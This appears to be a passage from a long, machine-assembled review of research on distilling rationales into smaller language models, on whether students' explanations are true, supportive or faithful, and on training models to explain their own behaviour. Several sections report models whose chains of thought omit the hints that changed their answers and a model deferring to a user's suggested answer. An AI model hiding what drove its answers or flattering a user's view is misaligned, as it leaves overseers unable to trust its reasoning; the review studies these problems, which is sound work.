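For the baseball question, this reduced the rationale to "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". Such fragments worked about as well as full rationales, which averaged 36 tokens. Words that people had picked out as important helped less. On QuaRel, GPT-2 scored 59.1% with labels alone, 67.1% with these words, and 71.0% with full rationales. Words that were only similar in meaning to the answer did not help, so the helpful words must be those that connect the question to the answer.

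The researchers also tested whether rationale-first students benefit only from extra computation, since each token a student writes before its answer gives the network another pass. They trained GPT-2 to write meaningless filler tokens before answering. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell, and it never matched that of rationale-first training. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain, but not all of it.

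### Rationales as extra supervision

These results make sense if rationales in answer-first training act as extra supervision. The rationale part of the loss, − log P(e | x, o), trains the same weights that choose the answer. A student that learns to predict "strength" and "throw" for the baseball question has to represent what the question is about, which can help it choose the bodybuilder. Word order would matter little here, but the words would have to relate to the question. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' finding that mismatched rationales do harm.

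A student trained to give its answer before its rationale can stop after the answer when it is used, so the accuracy it gains from training on rationales can't come from reasoning it writes down. The gain therefore isn't evidence that its rationales describe how it reaches its answers, although a rationale written after the answer can still be faithful.

Wadhwa and colleagues also estimated how early in GPT-2's layers the final label becomes predictable. For 80% of the questions that all versions of the student answered correctly, the answer-first student gave the label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The rationale-first student reached that point by layer 39 and the label-only student by layer 44. Rationales evidently changed how the student processed the question, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully explained how.

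In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found the same advantage for answer-first training on a wider range of tasks. They trained versions of GPT-2 and T5 with just under 0.8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, with GPT-3.5 as the main teacher. Each student was more accurate with answer-first training on nine tasks, less accurate on two and equally accurate on one.

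On CommonsenseQA, their GPT-2 student scored 52.7% when trained on labels alone, 56.4% when trained with the answer before the rationale, and 35.0% with the rationale first. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models had improved with rationale-first training on the same dataset, so whether it helps or hurts depends on details of the set-up.

GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was an exception for both students. But GPT-2's lead there was 7.0% to 6.6%, or about five of 1,319 problems, and both scores are too low to show much about the value of reasoning first.

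Chen and colleagues propose that answer-first rationales act as an "error amplifier": a student that picks a wrong answer then generates a rationale supporting it, which differs more from the teacher's, and the higher loss makes training focus on hard questions. They found that in answer-first training, the loss on wrongly answered questions diverged from the loss on the others. But their explanation is at best a conjecture, because the rationale part of the loss always includes the correct answer, so the student never has to justify a wrong one during training.

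They also trained a student to choose the order for each question. This student was at least as accurate as students using either fixed order on all 12 tasks, which suggests that some questions do benefit from reasoning first.

*Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. With only 900 training examples, the model improved strongly when rationales of one or two sentences followed the answer. Its performance fell when the rationales came first, in part because it became biased towards choosing the last option.

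### Justifying a known answer

The way a teacher produces its rationales can matter as much as their position. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee and colleagues trained two students that differed only in the prompt behind their training data:

1. Qwen3 8B wrote chains of thought for the same math problems with two prompts. One gave only the problem. The other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it.
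2. The researchers discarded chains with wrong final answers and kept the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced a correct chain.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3 8B on each set, with the reasoning before the answer.
4. They tested both students on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, without showing any answers.

The model scored 95.2% before this training. The student that learned from chains written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the student that learned from chains written with it scored 78.9%. Filtering for correct answers could not have prevented this drop, because every chain in both sets had passed that filter.

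Most of the drop in student scores came from asking the model to justify the answer. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to work the problem out first and state the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, students scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to the chain's writer already knowing the answer. A model solving a problem q has to search for the answer, so its chain c comes from P(c | q). If the model is instead given the answer a and asked to justify it, the chain comes from P(c | q, a) and can skip the search. In an invented example, the chain might begin "The total should be 42" and then argue for 42. A student trained to imitate this learns to name a number early, but it isn't given the answer to a new problem, so it has no basis for choosing the number.

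To measure this habit, the researchers computed the share of chains that state the answer early. If pos(c) is the point in chain c where the answer first appears, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, then for N chains

share = (1/N) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2]

The share was 26.6% for chains written without the answer, 47.4% for chains that justified the answer, and 36.0% when the prompt asked for a derivation first.

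Two further experiments make this explanation convincing. First, the researchers divided the 935 justifying chains into the 438 that stated the answer early and the 497 that didn't. Students trained on the early-answer chains scored 64.2%, while those trained on the others scored 86.2%. Students trained on chains written without the answer for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so differences between the problems can't explain the gap. Second, the researchers deleted from each early-answer chain the one line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text. This raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

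The damaged student had trained on shorter chains but wrote longer ones on the test. It gave no answer within the length limit on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. It was also less accurate on the problems that both students finished.

The loss was zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems and about 20 points on the hardest. It was 27 points on 60 problems from the AIME competition and 9.5 points on a programming test after similar training on code. Using the answer only for problems the model had failed, as STaR does, still caused a 4-point loss.

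Across eight models, those that stated the answer early much more often when they could see it also had larger losses (a correlation of 0.96). The researchers excluded a ninth model because its accuracy fell below 5% after either kind of training.

The two math students scored about the same on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the harm affects only tasks that require a derivation. But they trained these students on math problems, so the result shows only that the harm did not spread to multiple-choice questions. Rationales that justify known answers to multiple-choice questions might still harm students trained on them.

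### Predicting dementia

In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such rationales on a task with two labels. Their student models read a person's health history and predicted whether the person would develop dementia within five years. A typical history contains about 18 of 1,167 possible features. The teacher had access to the outcome when it wrote each rationale.

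Success was measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that the student gives a randomly chosen future patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. Random guessing gives 0.5. Over 504 configurations, students trained on labels alone averaged 0.734, while students that wrote a rationale first averaged 0.604 or 0.592, depending on the style of rationale.

The number of configurations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each trained student is counted seven times, with different ways of sampling its output, so there were only 72 training runs. All the tests also used the same 853 people. The gap is still wide, with the best rationale-first result (0.698) below the label-only median (0.755).

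The researchers then put the label before the same rationale text:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale-first | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Answer-first | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Answer-first training restored performance for both students. It is less clear whether it worked better than training on labels alone, because Qwen3 did slightly worse with it on a second measure.

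Poor rationales probably did not cause the drop. A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales as medically accurate and true to the records. Adding five worked examples with rationales to a prompt also raised the average ROC-AUC of untrained models from 0.563 to 0.648.

An accurate rationale may still be a poor basis for prediction. It might mention smoking or high weight, which are also common among people who don't develop dementia. The best rationale-first student wrongly predicted dementia for 86 people, compared with 26 for the best label-only student. The rationale-first student also relied more on signs of general ill health, such as eye disorders.

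Su and colleagues also point to a mismatch between training and use. In training, the label follows a rationale whose writer knew the outcome, but in use it follows the student's own rationale, which may be wrong. This resembles the problem with Jang and Lukasiewicz's rationale-first pipeline. The reordering experiment shows that order matters, but not which of these explanations is right.

### Choosing a label or deriving an answer

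The type of task explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Suppose a student gets 70% of questions right when it answers directly. When it writes a rationale first, 60% of its rationales are sound and lead to the right answer 95% of the time, while the rest are poor and do so 20% of the time. Its accuracy is then 0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.65, which is worse than answering directly. If it could answer only 10% of the questions directly, the same rationales would raise its accuracy from 10% to 65%.

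These numbers are invented, but CommonsenseQA and dementia prediction resemble the first case, because a student can often choose the label directly. Competition mathematics resembles the second case. DeepSeek's larger students reason at length before they answer such problems, and an answer-first student would have to state each answer without any working. But none of the studies here compared the two orders on students that could solve such problems.

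The size of the student may matter too, since small models write more bad rationales. But size can't be the whole explanation, because students with 7 and 8 billion parameters still predicted dementia better when they gave the answer before the rationale. No study here varied size widely while keeping the task and the rationales the same, so the effect of size is still a conjecture.

The effect of the rationales' source is harder to separate from the effect of their order. Wadhwa and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Su and colleagues all showed the teacher the correct answer before it wrote the rationales. Such rationales suit the answer-first order, because the student has also given an answer before it starts to explain. In the rationale-first order, the student has to imitate explanations written with knowledge of an answer it doesn't yet have. Part of the advantage of answering first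 may therefore come from how the teachers produced the rationales.

Li, Hessel and colleagues provide some support for this. Their teacher reasoned without seeing the answer. After they discarded wrong chains, rationale-first training clearly beat label-only training on the same three datasets that Wadhwa and colleagues used. But their 30 chains per question may account for some of the difference. Settling the question would take an experiment that combines both orders with both kinds of rationale. Lee and colleagues varied only the kind of rationale, and Su and colleagues varied only the order.

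A student that reasons before answering may become more accurate without learning to solve new kinds of problems. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* sampled 64 answers per medical question from an 8-billion-parameter model before and after distillation. The accuracy of the most common answer rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the average share of correct samples rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. Most of the newly correct answers had been the model's second most common answer before distillation. Distillation had mainly moved correct answers into first place where the counts were already close, which training on labels alone might also do. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) found that distilled models were significantly more accurate than models with ordinary instruction tuning, but that the causal influences it measured on their answers were almost the same.

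## How reliable students' explanations are, 2025 to 2026

A student's accuracy says little about its explanations, which can be reliable in three separate ways. The statements in a rationale may be true. They may support the answer. And they may describe what produced the answer, which is faithfulness. In the guitar example, a student that answered "entailment" might give any of these rationales:

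| Rationale | Is it true? | Does it support the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A black mesh skirt is black clothing. | Yes | Yes |
| The woman is playing a guitar. | Yes | No |
| All guitarists wear black. | No | Yes |

Readers can often tell from the text whether an explanation is true and whether it supports the answer, but not whether it describes what caused the answer. A student that had only matched the word "black" could have written any of the three explanations. The false one might even be faithful, if the student had learned from its training data that guitarists wear black.

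Most studies of students' explanations measure one of these properties, and their names for it can be misleading. Xie and colleagues, for instance, used "faithfulness" to mean support for the student's own answer. They also measured "soundness", or support for the correct answer. Their language-model judges found that only 73.2% of the teacher's rationales supported the correct answer, well below the share that supported the teacher's own answers.

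### Support on unfamiliar data

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested whether students can still justify their answers on data unlike their training examples. They fine-tuned 402 versions of T5 (770 million parameters) and 302 of OLMo (7 billion). The training examples came from e-SNLI or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose explanations GPT-3 wrote. Each student was trained on between 1 and 128 examples per class, or on the full dataset, and gave its answer before its explanation.

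The test data came from 19 other datasets: nine for natural language inference, six for fact-checking and four for detecting false statements in machine-written summaries. Crowdworkers rated rationales from 13 of the students on three of these datasets. They saw the correct label and judged whether the rationale justified it, on the same four-step scale Marasović and colleagues used. Three people rated each of 1,560 rationales.

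Yang and colleagues used the Acceptability score for all 19 datasets. This score comes from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on human judgments of SNLI explanations. Of the four automatic measures they compared, it agreed best with the crowdworkers, with a correlation of only 0.48. Both scores below are out of 100.

| Student | Training data | Examples per class | Human rating, 3 datasets | Acceptability, 19 datasets |
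|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | e-SNLI | 64 | 67.9 | 28.1 |
| T5 | e-SNLI | all | 67.8 | 34.3 |
| T5 | e-FEVER | 64 | 63.1 | 25.0 |
| T5 | e-FEVER | all | 65.3 | 19.1 |
| OLMo | e-SNLI | 128 | 64.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo | e-SNLI | all | 40.8 | 11.1 |
| OLMo | e-FEVER | 128 | 63.9 | 30.7 |
| OLMo | e-FEVER | all | 65.6 | 21.9 |

Crowdworkers judged that training on a few dozen examples per class worked about as well as training on a full dataset. The exception was OLMo, which did far worse when trained on all of e-SNLI. Yang and colleagues suspect that so much training on one dataset made it forget more general skills.

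T5's label accuracy also changed little with more examples, probably because T5 had already trained on inference datasets. OLMo's accuracy started low and kept improving, partly because it first had to learn the output format.

The dataset mattered more than how the researchers chose examples from it. They tried choosing examples at random, for diversity, or because their labels were ambiguous to the untrained model, and no method was consistently best for label accuracy. They also tried using a smaller version of the Acceptability model to filter out examples with poor explanations. For T5 with 64 e-SNLI examples per class, the filter raised the human rating from 62.1 to 67.9. With 128 e-FEVER examples per class, it raised the rating only from 58.9 to 61.1, which was below the 62.3 for random selection without a filter.

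Students with more accurate labels generally had higher Acceptability scores, which Yang and colleagues present as one of their main findings. But they calculated the score using the correct label, even when the student had chosen another. If a student answered "neutral" for the guitar player and wrote "a mesh skirt need not be black", the scoring model would evaluate that sentence as a reason for "entailment" and give it a low score. Part of the link between accuracy and explanation quality therefore comes from how the score is calculated.

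The crowdworkers rated only items the student had labelled correctly, so the study measures support for correct answers and does not cover the arguments these students make for wrong ones.

### What readers prefer

*Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods by how readers rated the explanations. The teacher was Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and the students were T5 models that answered CommonsenseQA questions. Some students learned with the two-task method of Hsieh and colleagues, some with SCOTT's counterfactual method, and some with both. In one version of the combined method, the teacher criticized and revised its explanations before the student trained on them.

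A total of 117 people rated explanations on a five-point scale for plausibility, understandability, completeness, satisfaction and contrastiveness (how well an explanation justifies one answer over the others). The student trained with both methods and revised explanations got the highest average rating, 0.28 points above the student trained with SCOTT's method alone and 0.15 above the two-task student. But at 770 million parameters, its accuracy was 1.9 points lower than the two-task student's.

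The ratings differed significantly only for completeness and contrastiveness, not for plausibility, so the revised explanations were more thorough but not clearly more convincing.

Readers preferred the two-task student's explanations to the counterfactual student's. Hendriks and colleagues think this conflicts with the results for SCOTT, but it need not, because SCOTT's tests measured whether a student's answer followed its rationale, while these readers judged how good an explanation seemed. The readers also saw only explanations for correct answers.

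### Are the statements true?

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* checked the statements themselves. The student was Qwen3 8B, and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers fine-tuned the student on the teacher's chains of thought for MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and compared its reasoning on 1,273 test questions before and after:

1. They took one chain of thought per question and split it into steps by a fixed rule.
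2. They gave a language model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the correct answer and a single step. It didn't see the rest of the chain, so a persuasive overall argument couldn't influence it.
3. The judge labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain, with instructions to ignore tone and fluency.
4. They calculated the error rate as wrong steps / (wrong steps + correct steps).

The student's accuracy with a single answer rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. But the error rate per step in its chains rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% in the teacher's own chains. Because the student's chains also shortened from an average of 8.8 steps to 7.0, the number of errors per chain rose by only about 30%.

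Discarding chains with wrong answers would not solve the problem. On the 784 questions where the student's chain ended in the right answer both before and after distillation, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A chain can rule out a wrong diagnosis for a false reason and still end at the right option.

The rates depend on the judge. Other judges and prompts gave increases of 7.7 to 19.8 points, and with the correct answer hidden from Kimi-K2.6, the rate rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. A clinical expert who didn't know the source of each step found errors in 27.4% of the student's steps before distillation, 40.7% after it, and 2.4% of the teacher's steps. The expert checked only 150 steps. If they were split evenly among the three sources, the increase amounts to six or seven steps, which is better evidence that errors increased than of how much they increased.

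The increase was smaller for larger students. The error rate rose from 31.5% to 37.9% for the student with 14 billion parameters, and from 22.8% to 30.6% for the one with 32 billion. Mistral 7B began with much lower accuracy, which rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, while its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%.

The researchers conclude that the danger arises when a student can write like an expert but doesn't know enough to get the details right, and when a short answer does little to constrain the reasoning. The error rate did not rise on the ARC science questions, which have short rationales. It rose from 6.7% to 11.3% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, even though the researchers treat arithmetic as outside the pattern because the teacher's steps were no cleaner than the original student's.

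The student hedged about as often after distillation as before (0.42 against 0.40), so words such as "may" or "likely" would not have alerted a reader to the change. Within a chain, a hedged step was about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, both before and after distillation. If the hedging rates are shares of steps, an unhedged step was wrong about 21% of the time before distillation and 41% after it. The later figure is close to the error rate for hedged steps before distillation (about 45%).

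This audit measures whether the steps are true, and the researchers say they did not score whether the steps reflected the model's computation. A step's truth doesn't establish whether it affected the answer, since models can rely on false steps and also state true ones that have no effect.

### Does the answer respond to the evidence?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and the teacher corrects its choice of each next token. If pₜ(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v at position t, rₜ(v) is the teacher's probability and T is the length of the response, the loss is

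L = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log [pₜ(v) / rₜ(v)]

The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every position.

The student was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter version. The questions came from QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers, and the student was given the paper along with the question. Xu and colleagues changed one fact in each paper so that the paper supported a different answer. To take an invented example, if a paper described a system trained on German text, they would change "German" to "French" throughout. The student then answered the question again using the edited paper.

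If it had answered correctly the first time and still gave the old answer, Xu and colleagues counted an evidence bypass:

Bypass rate = old answers kept after the edit / correct answers before the edit

They also split the responses into separate claims and checked whether the paper supported each one.

| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Bypass rate | Claims supported |
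|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| Teacher's chains of thought | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| The same, teacher sees the key passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |
| Paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

On-policy distillation made the student more accurate on the original papers but less responsive to their contents. The bypass rates have different denominators because each student answered different questions correctly, but the number of kept answers per 100 questions still nearly doubled, from about 10 to 19. Ordinary training on the teacher's chains of thought had a similar but smaller effect.

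After distillation, the student seems to have relied more on answers it already favoured. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student favoured the original answer before distillation, without seeing the paper. Distillation raised the bypass rate by about 5 points where this preference was weakest and by 20 where it was strongest. When they deleted the relevant evidence, the student correctly declined to answer in 14.4% of cases, down from 22.0% before distillation.

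The largest improvement came from showing the teacher the passage that contained the answer, but this requires people to mark the passage for every training question. As an alternative, Xu and colleagues trained the student on the original and edited papers together. Let s(a | D) be the average log-probability of the tokens in answer a, given paper D. For each paper, the extra loss is

max(0, 0.2 − s(supported answer | D) + s(other answer | D))

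If the scores are −0.5 for "French" and −0.4 for "German" when the model is given the edited paper, where "French" is correct, the loss is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3. The loss reaches zero once "French" leads by 0.2. With the original paper, "German" must lead by 0.2 instead. This method recovered 66% of the accuracy that on-policy distillation had lost on edited papers and kept 85% of its gain on the original ones. SCOTT used the same idea with two rationales instead of two versions of a paper.

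*JPO* (2026) used a similar test for students that predict outcomes in criminal cases. The teacher had the judgment when it wrote its rationales. Legal experts edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 test cases. The student's predictions changed appropriately much more often when the teacher's prompt required the teacher to reason forward from the facts than when the prompt let it start from the outcome.

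*JPO* treats such changes as a sign that the reasoning caused the prediction. But a student could change its prediction by reading the drug quantity directly from the case, without using its own rationale. Both studies test whether the evidence in the input affects the prediction, not whether the explanation does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't directly verify a model's internal reasoning.

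### Does the answer depend on the explanation?

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, came closer to testing the explanation's own role in producing the answer. They tested three of the students that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, on multiple-choice questions from five sources, and recorded each student's answer before and after its chain of thought. The students' answers changed in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

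This suggests that the students' reasoning determined many of their answers, but the 65% may be misleading. Without reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 19% on CommonsenseQA, which is no better than guessing, while an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 87%. If the first answer is close to random, almost any later answer will differ from it. On a reading test from the law school admission exam, the same student scored 86% both with and without reasoning.

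Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran a hint test like Young's, scoring how often the students' reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students scored 0.33 to 0.51 when the hint was a professor's opinion. When the hint was an answer hidden in metadata, the two smaller students scored at most 0.07, and the largest scored 0.17 on one dataset and 0.41 on another.

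In the smaller students, chains of thought that didn't mention the hint often still raised the probability of the hinted answer step by step, so the written reasoning influenced the answer while omitting the hint's role. The medical student model may be similar. After distillation, it was less committed to an answer before it began reasoning, even though more of its reasoning steps were false.

None of these studies measures the faithfulness of students trained on only a few explained examples, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. Yang and colleagues trained hundreds of such students but tested only their labels and how well their rationales supported the correct answer. DeepSeek's students had far more training data. In earlier work, Veerubhotla and colleagues tested few-shot students only by inserting labels, and Siegel and colleagues ran word-insertion tests on models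 that had explained examples only in their prompts. The word-insertion test would suit Yang and colleagues' students because they already write an answer and a rationale for pairs of sentences.

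## Training models to explain their own behaviour, 2024 to 2026

A teacher's rationale describes, at best, the teacher's reasons, which may differ from the student's. Better teachers and stricter filters don't solve this, because neither uses information about how the student reaches its answers.

From late 2024, several groups began measuring what influenced a model's answers, mostly by altering an input and running the model again, and used the results to train the same model's explanations. These methods try to make the explanation follow whatever produced the answer, whereas SCOTT had trained students to make their answers follow their rationales. Most of the models are general-purpose chat models rather than small students, and some of the explanations are only a word or a fixed sentence.

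### Highlights as a guide

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, went halfway. Their method, G-TEx, still trains on human rationales but also gives the model information about which words influenced a label:

1. Train a base model, either T5 or BART, to predict labels only.
2. In its last decoder layer, find the attention head (one of several parallel units that weight tokens) that matters most to the predicted label. Use its weights to pick out highlights, which can be single tokens, pairs of tokens from the two parts of the input, or pairs of phrases.
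3. Turn the highlights into a graph in which every input token is a node and edges connect the highlighted ones. In the guitar example, an edge might connect "black" in the premise with "black" in the hypothesis.
4. Insert a graph layer three quarters of the way up the encoder, and fine-tune the model to generate the label and then the human rationale.

The graph layer mixes each token's vector hᵥ with the vectors of the tokens connected to it. In the main version, the new vector is

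hᵥ′ = σ(W · [hᵥ, average of hᵤ over all connected tokens u])

where W contains learned weights and σ is a nonlinear function. The loss is the same as WT5's, except that the graph is an extra input.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated the rationales with the word-insertion test, using random adjectives. Each cell gives the failure rate among changed answers, followed by the failure rate over all inputs.

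| | e-SNLI, T5 | e-SNLI, BART | ComVE, T5 | ComVE, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.7% / 17.7% | 57.7% / 22.5% | 92.4% / 69.0% | 91.1% / 70.5% |
| Highlighted tokens listed after the input | 43.6% / 14.7% | 57.5% / 24.5% | 93.3% / 68.9% | 90.2% / 68.8% |
| G-TEx, single tokens | 33.8% / 11.1% | 44.7% / 14.8% | 90.5% / 57.5% | 87.9% / 58.3% |
| G-TEx, phrase pairs | 33.3% / 10.1% | 45.2% / 14.6% | 89.6% / 76.4% | 94.3% / 63.8% |

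On e-SNLI, the rationales left out influential words much less often, and the graph worked better than a plain list of the same tokens. On ComVE, the share of all inputs for which an inserted word changed the answer but was missing from the rationale fell by 11 to 12 points with single tokens. Dividing this share by the omission rate among changed answers gives the share of inputs whose answer changed. For T5, that fell from about 75% to 63%, which accounts for roughly 10 of the 11.5 points. When the answer did change, the rationales still omitted the inserted word nine times out of ten.

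Sun, a co-author of G-TEx, later said that its benefits depend on the model and the task. One weakness of the highlights is that they describe the model from step 1, and the fine-tuning in step 4 may change which words matter. Another is that they rely on attention, which Yuan and colleagues chose because it had done well on e-SNLI and ECQA. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues had found LIME's highlights more faithful than attention's.

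### One-word explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did without human rationales. They found the most influential word in each text by erasing words one at a time. If ŷ is the model's label for text x, and x₋w is the text with the placeholder REDACTED instead of word w, the influence of the word is

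I(w) = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x₋w)

The word with the highest value became the basis for training targets in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the targets are:

| Style | Target | The explanation passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | hate | removing the word changes the model's label |
| Redaction | I REDACTED waking up early. | the model labels this text differently |
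| Counterfactual | I love waking up early. | the model labels this text differently |

The models were Tulu-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are versions of Llama 2 with extra training on instructions. Doi and colleagues fine-tuned them on 50,000 explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from their earlier instruction training to limit forgetting. The three tasks were Sentiment140 (whether a Twitter post is positive or negative), SNLI and AG News (the topic of a news item). This table gives the share of explanations that passed before and after training:

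| | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 7 billion | 12.0% → 30.0% | 19.9% → 45.7% | 24.8% → 19.9% |
| Attribution, 13 billion | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction, 7 billion | 10.2% → 27.1% | 24.4% → 35.5% | 23.7% → 32.3% |
| Redaction, 13 billion | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual, 7 billion | 17.3% → 24.1% | 7.6% → 17.0% | 8.7% → 24.9% |
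| Counterfactual, 13 billion | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training the same models on correct labels instead usually had little effect or lowered them.

Most explanations still failed, as did most of the targets. On Sentiment140, erasing the target word changed the smaller model's label for only 34.2% of texts and the larger model's for 30.4%. With only two labels, the word whose erasure lowers the label's probability most is also the most likely to change the label, so almost no other choice of a single word could have done better, and many texts have no single word that decides the label.

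The targets are only as faithful as the erasure method that produces them, and this method can miss important words when several support the same label. In the invented example "I hate this awful weather", removing "hate" leaves "awful" to support the negative label, and removing "awful" leaves "hate". Both words may then get low scores, and a less important word could become the target.

Doi and colleagues then let the models list any number of words in their explanations on Sentiment140. Training raised the smaller model's attribution score from 21.6% to 45.1% and the larger model's from 23.4% to 43.5%. Removing a longer list of words from the text is more likely to change the label, so they also compared explanations with the same number of words. Only the attribution style improved consistently in that comparison.

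Attribution training carried over best to unseen tasks. After training on Sentiment140, the larger model gained 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on AG News, while the other two styles transferred poorly. However, training in one style often helped in another. For example, a model trained to name the decisive word in a post also got better at rewriting the post to change the label the model gave it.

### Rewarding explanations that predict

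Single words can't express most reasons. With counterfactual simulation training, Hase and Potts applied the same idea to free-text chains of thought. A chain earns a reward if it helps a simulator predict how the model answers an altered question:

1. Create pairs of questions. In the first version of the method, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the altered question leaves it out. In the second, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
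2. Have the model reason about and answer both.
3. Show the simulator the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the altered one.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
5. Train the model towards the successful reasoning and away from the unsuccessful, then repeat.

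If r⁺ and y⁺ are a successful chain and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ an unsuccessful pair, the loss is

L = − R · log P(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − P(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. The loss does not discourage the model from deferring to the professor, as long as its reasoning makes the deference clear.

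In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and suggests that the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the suggestion, argued that taking a donut is a minor matter and answered "no". After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would otherwise answer "yes", but would adjust to the user's view. It still answered "no", but a reader could now tell what it would have said without the suggestion.

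On SNLI questions with cues, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, while wrongly flagging fewer than 3% of the others. The improvement on related questions was far smaller. On SNLI, seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points after. On a set of questions about justice, the benefit rose from 1.5 to 3.0 points. The simulator also improved on two other datasets, but only because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. Training a model to report a known kind of influence is evidently much easier than making its reasoning informative in general.

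With the rewriting in step 4, gpt-oss-120b reached 81% on the combined score, which penalizes both missed and false claims of influence, on MMLU questions with types of cue that had not appeared in training. Reinforcement learning without rewriting levelled off at around 67%. It also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, compared with 133 with rewriting.

Training helped much less with cues that argue against an option, such as a fake programming comment that calls the option incorrect. For the largest Qwen3 model, training raised the combined score from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an option, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Cues against an option still changed 18% of the model's answers, compared with 22% for cues in favour. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on related questions.

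### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to explain itself also changes the weights that produce its answers. Explanations collected beforehand therefore describe an earlier version of the model, and a model that learned them perfectly could be wrong about itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this happens. They asked models how an answer would change without a certain part of the input, such as a hint, and trained them to reply in a fixed form. Here is a case in which training has changed the model's behaviour:

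| | Answer with hint | Answer without hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | The response would change to B. |
| Current model | B | B | The response would not change. |

All training explanations came from the original model. If q is a question about the hint, e the explanation, x an ordinary input and y an answer, the loss is

L = − log P(e | q) + λ · KL(P₀(y | x) ‖ P(y | x))

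P₀ stands for the original model's probabilities. The second term measures how far the current model's answers have moved from the original's and is zero if they are identical. It reduces the change in behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

The main model was Qwen3 8B. On unseen MMLU questions with hints, the trained model's explanations matched the original model's behaviour in 78.5% of cases and its own current behaviour in about 88%. When the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time. This figure was 82% for judgments of fault in Reddit stories, where the cue was whether the prompt framed the story in the first or third person, and 63% for predictions of whether a description of the user's role would affect a refusal. Guo and colleagues call this match between explanations and current behaviour introspective coupling. Without the second term, the model's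 behaviour changed more, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

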